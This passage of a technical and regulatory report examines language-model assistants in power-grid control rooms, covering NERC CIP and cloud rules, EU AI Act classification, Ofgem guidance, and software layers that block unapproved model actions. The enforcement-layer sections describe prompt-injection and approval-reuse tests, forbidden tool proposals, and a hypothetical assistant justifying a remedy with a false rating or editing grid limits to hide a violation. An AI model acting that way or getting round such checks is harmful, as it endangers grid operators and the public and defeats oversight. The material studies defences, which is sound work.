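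FERC made the change because an attacker could strike many low-impact sites at once and do far more damage than at any single site. A language model that runs dozens of small solar or battery plants poses a similar risk, because one faulty instruction could reach all of them at once, even though each plant alone falls in the tier with the fewest rules. Order 918 makes it harder for an intruder to send such an instruction but does not address a model that produces one by mistake.

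### Cloud hosting and the 100-series

Many language models run on their supplier's servers, which is itself an obstacle for a system in the medium or high tier. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, traces the problem to the standards' origins in the early 2000s. The standards are based on the assumption that a company owns and controls its critical hardware. Even if a cloud provider has excellent security, the utility has to prove compliance with evidence that the provider holds.

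According to Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address?*, also by Alrich, cloud providers cannot supply the evidence for the more than 100 requirements and parts of requirements that apply to medium- and high-impact systems, so most cloud use by these systems is impossible today. Alrich says companies can still run a low-impact control centre in the cloud and use online software that handles sensitive information about medium- and high-impact systems. Few have done either, which he blames on a lack of guidance from NERC.

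A utility therefore could not realistically use a hosted model for the overload assistant in closed loop at a large control centre, even though no rule bans AI there. It could run a downloadable model on its own servers, or use a hosted model as an adviser outside the scope of the test, as long as it protected any sensitive system details it sent to the supplier. The cloud problem thus pushes owners towards advisory use for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model's decisions. NERC is working to remove this problem.

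That work is NERC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, which aims to make cloud services usable and auditable under the CIP standards. The project has proposed a parallel "100-series" of standards. According to Morgan Lewis, a company would choose between the old and new standards for each system. The new ones would set security objectives, such as limiting access to those who need it for their work, and let the company choose the controls. They would cover services as well as equipment. A separate cloud standard would address where data may be stored and how the provider and the utility divide responsibility.

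The training company HSI expects the main compliance document to be a security plan that records each control and who is responsible for it (*NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series*, 2026). NERC took informal comments on drafts of four standards, CIP-102-1, CIP-103-1, CIP-105-1 and CIP-113-1, from 8 July to 21 August 2026. In August, HSI expected formal comments and balloting later in the year (*NERC CIP 100 Series*, 2026). NERC aims to finish the project by the end of 2027, and FERC would still have to approve the result.

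The 100-series could make a hosted model legally practical in a control centre, but much would depend on the supply contract. Morgan Lewis advise companies to consider terms on audit rights, stored logs, incident support, subcontractors and notice of changes. A small utility may struggle to get such terms from a large AI company. Objectives also leave more room for argument than detailed rules do. For example, a utility would want to know before an audit whether a supplier's unannounced update to a hosted model means the utility has failed to protect a configuration that affects security.

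### How NERC's roadmap ranked AI

In January 2026 NERC published a review of whether the CIP standards still protect the grid against new threats. The review, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), narrowed an initial list of 34 security risks to 22 for full assessment. Staff from NERC and the regional entities scored each risk for likelihood, impact and the strength of existing protections, then adjusted the results using an industry survey from July 2025. The survey drew 88 responses, 43 of which indicated fatigue at the number of risks to rank (Buchanan, *CIP Roadmap*, NERC, 2026).

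The industry ranked attacks on AI tools 18th. NERC's staff ranked them 21st, which was also the risk's final rank, ahead only of the risk that regulation lags behind technology. NERC warns against reading the scores as precise ranks and prefers to treat them as high, medium or low, so the difference between 18th and 21st means little.

The low score has more to do with likelihood than with impact. NERC rated the impact of attacks on AI tools at 3.33 out of 5, the same as for weak security at low-impact sites, which finished 12th, but rated their likelihood at only 2.25. Explosive-carrying drones finished seventh, with the same score for existing protections and a slightly higher impact of 3.67, but a likelihood of 4. Two of NERC's likelihood criteria are past incidents and attack methods already in use, so a new technology almost inevitably starts with a low score. That score is a fair guide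 to what to fix first in 2026, but poor evidence that AI tools will remain a minor risk once many control rooms use them.

NERC also assessed a very narrow risk. Its definition covers attackers who poison the data used to train AI, and its example is an automatic voltage system that makes transformers adjust back and forth until customers lose power. The definition leaves out prompt injection, a more direct way to attack a language model that reads emails and procedures. It also leaves out mistakes made without any attacker, which is understandable in a security review but means that the ranking does not cover the risk of bad advice. The only measure NERC matched to AI attacks was a set of focused incident response plans.

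None of the roadmap's proposals for the standards is specific to AI. In the near term NERC wants to:

- require multi-factor authentication for people who connect remotely to low-impact systems
- study encryption for grid data that travels over public or carrier-run networks
- give the cloud project high priority.

NERC plans to assess later the risks from smaller solar, wind and battery plants, as well as basic security practices across all grid systems, such as keeping an accurate equipment list. By July 2026, according to Buchanan, teams had started work on the authentication and encryption proposals, and the cloud project had been moved up in priority. The cloud project will probably affect language models most, since it would open medium- and high-impact systems to hosted software. NERC would then be making it easier to use a model in the control room before proposing any rule about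 what the model does there.

### State inquiries

State regulators have begun to ask about tools that the CIP standards do not cover. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission launched an inquiry into how electric, gas and water utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities will have to report on their AI operations twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service, all of which would usually fall outside the 15-minute test.

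Connecticut may conduct a similar review. On 13 October 2026 the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the Public Utilities Regulatory Authority for one. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI* reports that they want utilities to disclose every AI system, its objectives and the level of human oversight. The proposed scope includes grid operations, storm response and outside suppliers. The petitioners say it is unclear how much the state's utilities use AI, and their examples of failure concern weather and wildfire forecasts, not control rooms.

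These inquiries could bring advisory assistants to a regulator's attention for the first time, because they cover AI use in general, regardless of how fast a failure would harm the grid. Their reach is limited because state commissions regulate local utilities, while FERC oversees regional grid operators such as CAISO and PJM, which have some of the strongest reasons to use language models. Reporting a tool to a state commission also does not mean that the commission has approved it. However, a utility that has to describe each assistant's purpose and human oversight can use the same record to justify how it classified the assistant under the 15-minute test.

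## Which mandatory rules apply in the European Union and the United Kingdom

An assistant's status under the European Union's AI Act depends mostly on its purpose, whereas the North American rules focus mostly on how quickly its failure could harm the grid. A tool can therefore be covered by one set of rules but not the other. Britain has no equivalent of the Act, so companies there follow general safety and security law and guidance from Ofgem, the energy regulator.

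The AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system (or has one developed) and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers anywhere in the world that sell into the EU, so an American company that supplies control-room software to a Spanish grid operator must comply.

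### Annex III and the meaning of "safety component"

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. Control-room software is not normally such a product. It is more likely to be high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes AI meant to serve as a safety component in the supply of electricity (point 2).

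The definition of a safety component changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property, whatever its purpose.

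*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the failure test can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), an analysis by the compliance company Modulos, mentions software that times lift doors for efficiency. A timing error could still injure someone.

Recitals, the introductory explanatory paragraphs of an EU law, narrow the term "safety component", although they cannot override the articles. Under recital 7 of the Omnibus, a system has no safety function if it is meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or automation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that Article 6 now contains a similar exclusion, but that systems whose failure would endanger people still count as safety components. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation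 narrowing the scope of the safety component*, the exclusion starts to apply on 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties for electricity begin.

Recital 55 of the original Act, quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, further narrows "safety component" for infrastructure to a component that directly protects the infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure can function without. Components used solely for cybersecurity do not count. The distinction between protecting infrastructure and operating it comes from the negotiations over the Act. Jama Software's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure* gives the example of a dam, where the technology that monitors water pressure is a safety component, but the mechanism that releases water is part of the management system.

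### The Commission's draft guidelines

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But national authorities will probably use them as a starting point, so a provider who departs from them should keep a written justification.

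McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises the draft's three conditions for classing a system as high-risk. The system must be meant as a safety component, it must serve the management and operation of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity". Governments designate critical entities under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. The same assistant could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small local utility.

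The third condition is the most open to challenge. Modulos doubts that it follows from the Act's own wording. It also depends on governments implementing the directive, which most had not done by September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*. A utility can require high-risk compliance in its purchase documents without having to tell suppliers whether it is a critical entity.

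The European Commission reads "safety component" narrowly, so a system qualifies only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting situations that may directly cause physical harm, limiting that harm, or supervising another system that performs a safety function. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this reading to electricity.

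| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site's perimeter | Demand forecasts, where other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data, to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Detection of anomalies in grid data that an operator then checks |
| | Warnings of likely outages, as one precaution among several |
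| | Forecasts of grid imbalance, even though errors could affect stability |

The two examples of anomaly detection are hard to reconcile, because operators usually check the results of a tool that supports their decisions. The Commission may be distinguishing live decisions about critical functions from analysis used to improve operations later, but its second example also covers ordinary support for operators.

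The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. It argues that a false warning causes no outage, which is usually true, but the greater danger is an outage that the tool fails to predict while operators are relying on it.

### Is the overload assistant a safety component?

| Role | For high-risk status | Against | Prudent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching procedures | Weak, unless operators depend on it in emergencies | It only supplies information | Not high-risk |
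| Advising on the overload | It supports decisions about load distribution | Operators can manage without it | Arguable |
| Preparing the command | A wrong command can make the overload worse | An operator must approve it | High-risk |
| Closed-loop use | A wrong command reaches the grid directly | It belongs to the management system | High-risk |

These classifications assume that the utility is a critical entity. Lawyers could disagree first about the assistant's purpose. Relieving line B keeps the line from being damaged or sagging towards people, which fits the phrase "risks to health and safety of persons or property". A supplier could reply that redispatch is routine optimisation and that the relays provide the protection. This argument is more convincing for a tool that reduces costs on a normal day than for one sold to deal with overloads.

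The overload assistant is the most borderline case. The Commission excludes tools that merely give the control room more information, but this assistant proposes a specific change to two power stations. If it mixes them up and the operator follows its advice, the overload grows. The Commission's reassurance about false warnings therefore does not apply to the assistant.

According to Cuatrecasas, human involvement does not rule out high-risk status under the Commission's draft, because that status depends on the system's intended purpose. Under the North American test, by contrast, a separate approval in the EMS may keep the assistant out of scope.

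Closed-loop use is best compared to traffic control. The Commission treats AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not an analytics platform that only provides insights. A model that monitors line flows and redispatches generation resembles the first. A supplier could cite recital 55 and the dam example to argue that the assistant runs the grid, so it belongs to the management system and cannot be a safety component. That reading would impose the fewest requirements on the model with the most control. It also fits poorly with the binding definition, which covers any component whose failure endangers people or property.

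It is unclear whether the failure test applies to Annex III. Point 2 covers AI "intended to be used" as a safety component, and a supplier could argue that an accidental danger is not an intended use. Until a court decides, a utility should not rely on that argument for software that can change the output of power stations.

A provider also could not avoid the rules by classifying the assistant's alarm reader, solver interface and command writer separately. Modulos quotes a passage of the draft that treats several AI systems as one if their combined output serves a high-risk purpose, and the passage explicitly names agentic systems. Parts with truly separate functions can still have their own classification.

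### The Article 6(3) exemptions

A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. Article 6(3) lists four kinds of task that qualify. The examples here are from control rooms.

- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting alarms by substation.
- Improving work that a person has already finished, such as tidying the wording of a switching order.
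- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement, such as flagging unusual redispatches for later review.
- A preparatory task, such as finding the procedure that an engineer will use in an assessment.

The overload assistant does not fit any of these exemptions well. A proposed command that names two stations and 120 MW is meant to influence the operator's decision, although the supplier might call it preparatory because the operator still decides. The Commission reads the exemptions narrowly and, according to Modulos, excludes scoring and ranking from "narrow procedural" tasks. McCann FitzGerald expect the exemptions to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a supporting task.

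A provider who uses an exemption must document the assessment before the system goes into use, and must register the system. A provider who concludes that the system was never on the Annex III list has to do neither. Modulos notes that this gives providers an incentive to avoid the exemption. A utility should ask its supplier for the written reasoning in both cases.

### Who is the provider when a utility buys a model?

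If a supplier sells a finished overload assistant under its own name, the supplier is the provider and the utility is the deployer. If the utility buys access to a general-purpose model, writes the prompts, connects the solver and installs the result in its own control room, the utility is normally the provider of that assistant. Under the Act, putting a system into service for one's own use is enough, even without a sale.

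Under Article 25(1), a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, a utility might buy a tool for searching procedures and then connect it to the EMS to prepare redispatch commands. This changes the tool's purpose, so the utility takes on the provider's duties.

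The original supplier must cooperate with the new provider and share the necessary technical information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to document their models for companies that build on them, but this documentation may not cover grid operation. A utility that expects to become the provider should secure the missing information in the contract before it starts building.

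Organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because users can apply them to anything (DLA Piper, 2026). Under the Commission's draft, the answer depends on how the provider presents the tool. If the provider markets it for every purpose without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the tool's intended purpose may include those uses. A one-line exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the tool managing a grid emergency.

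### Duties and self-assessment

The main duties of a high-risk system's provider are in Articles 9 to 15.

| Duty | What it involves for the overload assistant |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable failures, such as reversed stations or a late answer, reduce the risk, and test against limits chosen in advance |
| Data governance | Show that the training and test data suit the purpose |
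| Documentation and logs | Describe the system and its tests, and automatically record events that an investigator would need |
| Instructions | Tell the operator about the assistant's accuracy, limits and known weaknesses |
| Human oversight | Let operators understand, override and stop the assistant, and warn them against trusting it too readily |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declare the accuracy, keep performance consistent, and resist attacks such as manipulated inputs |

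The provider also needs a quality management system and must monitor the assistant after release. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the assistant, and keep its logs for at least six months.

Data governance is a particular problem for a utility that has become the provider because, although it can choose test cases that represent its own grid, it still depends on the model's developer for the training records. The accuracy duty is vague. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the provider to justify it, whereas a SIL sets a maximum failure rate. A provider might declare that the assistant chose an acceptable remedy in 95% of test cases, but the Act contains no figure a control room could use to judge whether 95% is enough.

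Providers must report serious incidents to the national authority, including deaths, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The general deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for an infrastructure disruption. A blackout that ends the same evening is serious, but lawyers could argue about whether it is irreversible. Electricity companies may already have to report the same event under the directive on critical entities. The Commission's draft guidance, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, covers how the Act limits duplicate reports.

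An AI system for electricity under Annex III does not need approval from an outside body. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Recital 43 of the Omnibus confirms that, among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. A utility acting as provider could voluntarily use an independent assessor, as IEC 61508 requires. It should do so for closed-loop use, because otherwise the team that built the assistant may also be the only one to judge it.

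National authorities can inspect the documentation later and order corrections. For a large company, fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

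Systems already on the market before the high-risk duties apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under recital 39, a supplier may keep selling new units of the same type and model if the design stays the same. A utility could therefore launch the overload assistant in November 2027 and run it unchanged without meeting the high-risk duties. Replacing the underlying language model would probably end the exemption. A major redesign to correct a dangerous flaw might also end it, which gives the owner an incentive to postpone the correction. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so some state-owned grid operators may need to check whether this deadline applies to them.

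Harmonised standards should provide the technical detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. The European standards bodies missed both dates. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

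The published standard can help a company organise its reviews and records, but following it does not show whether an assistant confuses two power stations. Until the remaining standards are published, providers can comply by making their own technical case. A utility that starts now should keep its test results in enough detail to compare them with those standards later.

### NIS2 and the electricity cybersecurity code

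NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers electricity companies whether or not their AI is high-risk. They must manage the security risks in their networks and supply chains, and senior management must approve and oversee the measures. After a significant incident, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A hosted language model would belong in the supply-chain assessment, because an attack on its supplier could expose grid data or change the model's answers.

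The electricity sector also has its own cybersecurity network code for cross-border electricity flows. It requires repeated risk assessments at EU, regional, national and company level. *Risk assessment methodology*, which supports the code, contains separate thresholds for "high-impact" and "critical-impact" cases. Companies with critical-impact processes need stronger controls than those with high-impact ones.

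The European Union's text may limit these assessments to risks from cyber-attacks. If so, they would cover prompt injection but not an assistant that reverses the stations by itself.

### Ofgem's guidance for Great Britain

Ofgem published the guidance *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025. It covers Great Britain but not Northern Ireland, which has its own energy regulator. The guidance describes good practice and creates no new legal duties. Ofgem wants the sector's use of AI to be safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, and it recommends suitable governance, risk management and staff skills. Its approach is proportionate, so a company should take more care over a model that affects grid operation than over one that drafts letters.

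Existing law still requires network companies to meet their licence conditions and the rules on electrical safety, and to protect employees and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. Britain's 2018 Network and Information Systems Regulations cover the security of essential services. HSE's expectations for alarms and operators, described earlier, would still apply at a plant that relied on a language model's advice to reduce risk.

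Ofgem leaves the most difficult technical decisions to the company. Its guidance does not list high-risk uses as Annex III does, and it does not specify an acceptable error rate for an overload assistant or how many tests are needed to establish that rate. The company also decides when an operator must approve an action and what evidence justifies removing that approval. This gives a British utility more freedom than an EU provider to match its evidence to the task, but the first time it has to defend its choice of error rate to a regulator may be after something has gone wrong.

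## Limiting the model's actions with conventional software

Most proposals for using a language model near grid operations share one design. The model interprets the operator's request, chooses a calculation and explains the result. Conventional software does the calculation, checks any proposed action and carries it out. An enforcement layer between the model and the grid's systems blocks any action that preset rules don't allow, regardless of the model's reasoning.

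Engineers can specify, review and test this software layer as they would any other program, which they cannot do with the model. Rules in the model's prompt are a poor substitute, because the model may not follow them. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* that telling a model to respect physical limits does not remove the need to calculate whether its answer respects them.

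### The parts of the layer

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes one of the best-documented examples, a system that connects language models to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The system has every part described here except a power-flow check on each proposed grid command.

The first part is a list of permitted tools, and the layer blocks calls to any others. The Greek system permits nine tools, for tasks such as retrieving measurements or simulating a line outage. The overload assistant from the earlier example would need tools to read the grid's state, run a power flow and prepare a redispatch, but none to open a breaker. The list works only if the layer is the model's sole route to the grid's systems, so the model must not have its own passwords.

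Next, the layer checks the arguments, which are the details the model fills in for each tool. The power station must exist, and 120 MW must be within the range the tool accepts. This catches misspelt names and impossible dates, but not dangerous commands. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested argument checks on a small simulated grid, using a program that generated random commands in place of a language model under attack. The program produced 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials, all correctly formed. Argument checks stopped none of them, and a filter for suspicious wording stopped about half.

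A limit on steps keeps the model from calling tools indefinitely. The Greek system allows five steps by default. A step limit doesn't cap how long the model takes, so a control room also needs a time limit, such as the 560-second maximum calculated earlier for the overload assistant.

The layer then simulates how each proposed action would affect the current grid. Rafy's layer releases a command only if the network would stay connected, with lines and generators within their limits and load shedding within a set budget. It released none of the 421 unsafe commands. However, Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe as the layer uses to check them, so this result shows that the program follows its rule, but not that the rule matches a real grid. In the overload example, the check would immediately catch the reversed power stations because it would predict 632 MW on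 a line with an emergency limit of 600 MW.

The release rule is harder to write when the grid is already outside its limits, which is when the operator most needs help. A strict rule would block a change that lowers the flow on line B from 560 to 524 MW, because 524 is still above the continuous limit of 500. A rule that accepts any improvement would release it, but it is the inadequate 60 MW proposal that the assistant justified with a false weather rating. One compromise is to release partial remedies but keep the alarm and the 30-minute clock running until the measured flow falls below 500 MW.

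The choice of simulation also limits which problems the software can catch. Rafy's layer uses a simplified power flow that ignores voltage, so it could not detect the kind of problem that blacked out Spain and Portugal. It also doesn't simulate the loss of a further element, which a control room would need to do to satisfy the N-1 rule. Meng and colleagues point out that even a full power flow cannot show whether the grid would remain stable after a disturbance.

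Operator approval should apply to one specific action. In the Greek system, the layer issues a single-use code for each proposed action that needs approval, and the action runs only if the operator approves it with that code. The code is tied to the operator, the session, the tool and the exact arguments, so if the operator approves 120 MW and the model then requests 160 MW, the code does not work. The code expires after five minutes by default. The grid can change in that time, so the layer should repeat its power-flow check just before it sends the command.

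The layer also controls the numbers in the answer. The model receives solver results as numbered facts and refers to them by label, and the layer inserts the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number of its own, the layer withholds the answer and shows the solver's summary instead.

Finally, a log records every tool call, refusal, approval and answer. Rafy's layer links each entry mathematically to the one before, so later changes to an entry are detectable.

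### Falling back to normal procedure

After a refusal, a person or another system has to relieve line B. When Rafy's layer refuses a command, it takes no action, lists the limits the command would have broken, and passes the problem to a person or a separately certified controller.

That person needs enough time to act. In the overload example, the operator needs ten minutes to find a remedy unaided and must approve it by minute 20. The assistant's first attempt can take 560 seconds. If the layer refuses the result and allows a second attempt of the same length, the operator may not take over until nearly minute 19. The layer should therefore allow only one full attempt. By minute 10, it should stop the assistant, cancel any waiting proposal and show the operator the written procedure, the live measurements and the reasons for any refusal. A conventional optimal power flow, started at the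 same time as the assistant, could give the operator a remedy to start from.

The operator's normal controls must not depend on the layer. If the layer crashes, it should send no commands, but the operator must still be able to change the power stations' output through the EMS. Operators also need regular practice without the assistant. In closed-loop use, if nobody would be ready to take over within ten minutes, the fallback has to be an automatic conventional controller.

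### The Greek digital-twin experiment

Mylonas and colleagues tested their layer on a model of the Greek grid with 35 nodes and 46 lines, using historical measurements. They wrote 118 tasks. Some were ordinary requests, such as finding the day's highest demand or running a power flow. Others involved missing data, failed services, malformed requests or attacks, including prompt injection and attempts to reuse an old approval. Four rules had to hold in every run:

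- Only permitted tools run.
- No run exceeds its step limit.
- No tool with side effects runs without the operator's approval.
- Every number in the answer comes from the calculation software or the checked request.

The main model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, is small enough for a utility to run on one graphics processor. It attempted each task five times, for 590 runs in total. It chose the right tool in 96.5% of the runs where the researchers scored that choice, and it completed 93.7% of all tasks. It broke none of the four rules. Under attack, it proposed forbidden tools 15 times, and the layer blocked every attempt.

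In a second study, four models each attempted every task three times. Their success rates ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%, but none of the 1,416 runs included a rule violation. The next section covers the statistical meaning of that result. The layer's checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with nearly two seconds for the language model.

The researchers also ran the main model without the layer.

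| Result over three repetitions | With the layer | Without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that took an action without the required approval | 0 | 45 of 45 |
| Answers with fully supported numbers | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 (39.2%) |
| Runs that exceeded the step limit | 0 of 354 | 8 of 354 |
| Correct tool choice in ordinary tasks | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Success in ordinary tasks | 92.5% | 47.3% |

The approval result is unsurprising, because without the layer there was no approval step to enforce. In the last two rows, the model chose tools almost as well without the layer but completed only about half as many ordinary tasks, mostly because its answers contained unsupported numbers. But this comparison removed several safeguards at once. When the researchers switched off only the two parts of the layer that handle numbers, unsupported numbers reached the operator in just 9 of 132 runs.

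They also switched off other checks one at a time. Without argument checks, half of the malformed requests went through. Without the step limit, one run made 14 tool calls.

Another comparison kept the layer but replaced the language model with fixed rules. This version also broke none of the four rules, but it completed only 77.4% of ordinary tasks, mainly because it could not handle requests that needed more than one step. A menu might therefore be enough for a control room whose staff ask a few standard, single-step questions.

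The experiment's perfect record is good evidence that software can hold a language model to procedural rules, but it does not show that the commands the software allows are safe for a grid. No run sent a command to a grid, and the three tools that needed approval only started simulations or forecasts. A test program approved the proposals in place of a human operator, so the experiment did not test whether people notice bad ones. Many of the 118 tasks came from templates, and the set had only 87 distinct wordings. The attack tests assumed that nobody had tampered with the software layer itself.

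### Checks in four other grid tools

The four tools in this table check very different things before they present a result.

| Tool | Main check | What decides that a result is acceptable | Operator's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGridGPT | Simulates each recommendation | Filters applied to the simulation results | Chooses a remedy and carries it out |
| GridMind | Data format, solver convergence, power balance and grid limits | Validation software, with the model interpreting its results | No approval step described |
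| X-GridAgent | Compares the results with the task | The language model | No approval step described |
| PowerChain | Confirms that the tools ran without errors | Error messages from the tools | Designed to work without one |

eGridGPT has the most thorough checks on paper. Choi and colleagues describe an 11-step process in which a simulation filters the first recommendations. The operator can then add a complication, such as a failed communications link, and the system simulates and filters the options again. The published case study, however, did not test these filters.

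Jin and colleagues write that GridMind takes its numbers from solver results and retries or asks for clarification when a check fails. The missing 374 MW in its demonstration shows why a failed check also has to block the answer.

X-GridAgent's language model decides whether a task is complete and may try more tools, up to a set maximum. Wen and Chen explain that one group of these tools can edit the grid model, including its voltage limits. This is useful for planning studies, but a control-room assistant with the same access could make a violation disappear by changing the limit. The enforcement layer should use a copy of the limits that the language model cannot edit.

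*PowerChain* (Badmus, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" to mean a weaker check. The software runs the model's chosen sequence of tools and, if a tool returns an error, prompts the model to revise the sequence. A power flow calculation for the wrong part of the network can pass this check because it can finish without an error.

Mylonas and colleagues rate the runtime controls in all four tools as partial, and Rafy finds no explicit safety gate in GridMind. Both compare the tools with their own systems and judge their own to be best. A paper describing a tool may also omit a safeguard that the software has. Still, the tools' own descriptions support the criticism. The gaps would matter much more if someone connected the tools to an EMS than they do while engineers use them for studies.

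### Errors that pass every check

An enforcement layer checks only the rules that someone has written. Suppose the overload assistant relieves line B by raising the output of an eastern station that the operator was holding in reserve for the evening peak. Every line stays within its limits, so the layer releases the command, and the city is short of power at the peak. In three runs of the Greek experiment, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request named two. The tool and arguments were valid, so the proposal broke no rule.

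The layer also can't catch a warning that the assistant leaves out. If the assistant's alarm summary omits the overload on line B, the layer has no command to simulate. The EMS must therefore keep running its own contingency analysis and display the results separately from the assistant's text.

Checking that a tool supplied each number gives some protection against misleading explanations. The Greek system would withhold the false claim about a 530 MW weather limit, because no tool had supplied that number. But the layer would let through a claim that the weather had raised the limit "enough", because it contains no number. Numbers that a tool did supply can also mislead. In five of the Greek experiment's runs, the model retrieved the wrong data but of a similar kind, such as a solar forecast when the operator wanted a wind forecast. The layer labels each figure with its source, so a careful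 reader could notice the mistake.

### A wrong rating for line B

Errors in the grid data are the hardest to catch because every check can depend on the same wrong data. Suppose a repair has left line B with a weaker section that can carry only 470 MW continuously, but the records still list the limit as 500 MW. The assistant proposes the usual 120 MW redispatch. The layer predicts a flow of 488 MW and releases the command for approval. The operator looks up the limit in the EMS, sees 500 MW and approves. The line then carries 18 MW more than it safely can, perhaps for hours, and may sag into a tree.

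A correct remedy would have to move (560 − 470) / 0.6 = 150 MW. At 10 MW a minute this takes 15 minutes, so the deadline for approval was minute 15, not minute 20. The assistant, the layer and the operator all reached the same wrong answer because they used the same record.

Rafy measured how much such errors weaken a power-flow check. The check accepted about 10% of unsafe actions when the real line ratings were 5% below those in the model, and 30% when they were 20% below.

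Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, found a similar weakness in a simulated local grid where solar plants asked to export more power. When the records assigned a plant to the wrong one of the grid's three phases, a conventional check approved 42% of unsafe requests. It did even worse when an attacker supplied false measurements. Xia's improved check used separate meter readings and tried part of each action first, to compare the grid's response with the prediction. With the same phase errors, it approved 12% of unsafe requests. However, it also refused 22% of safe requests even when the data were correct, although Xia had deliberately chosen requests close to the voltage limit.

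Xia also let two Claude models, from the AI company Anthropic, choose whether to use the improved check. They used it in at least 93% of runs. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because almost all of them came from actions that the check had wrongly approved. Compulsory checking is still necessary, since an owner cannot assume that every model will use the check as often. Compulsory checking blocked every command from a simple script that never used the check.

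Trying part of the action first would not show whether line B's real limit was 500 or 470 MW, because a 40 MW trial should lower the flow by 24 MW in either case. A sensor that measures the line's temperature or sag would provide independent evidence. The layer could also apply a 10% safety margin and treat the limit as 450 MW. The assistant would then have to move at least 183 MW instead of 100 MW, which costs more and takes over 18 minutes. The two stations might not be able to change their output by that much.

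### When the layer itself needs a SIL

The layer does not need a SIL if it only filters poor advice, and independent relays and shutdown systems protect people and equipment. It becomes a safety function if the owner relies on it to prevent injury or damage. This is most likely in closed-loop use, but it can also happen when the owner relies on the layer to prevent more emergencies than a shutdown system was designed to handle.

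Suppose that, without the layer, a closed-loop model would send a command that endangers someone about once a year, and that the owner can tolerate this only once in 200 years. The layer can then let through at most one such command in 200, a failure probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the layer protects only the electricity supply, IEC 61508 does not require a SIL, though its development methods would still be useful.

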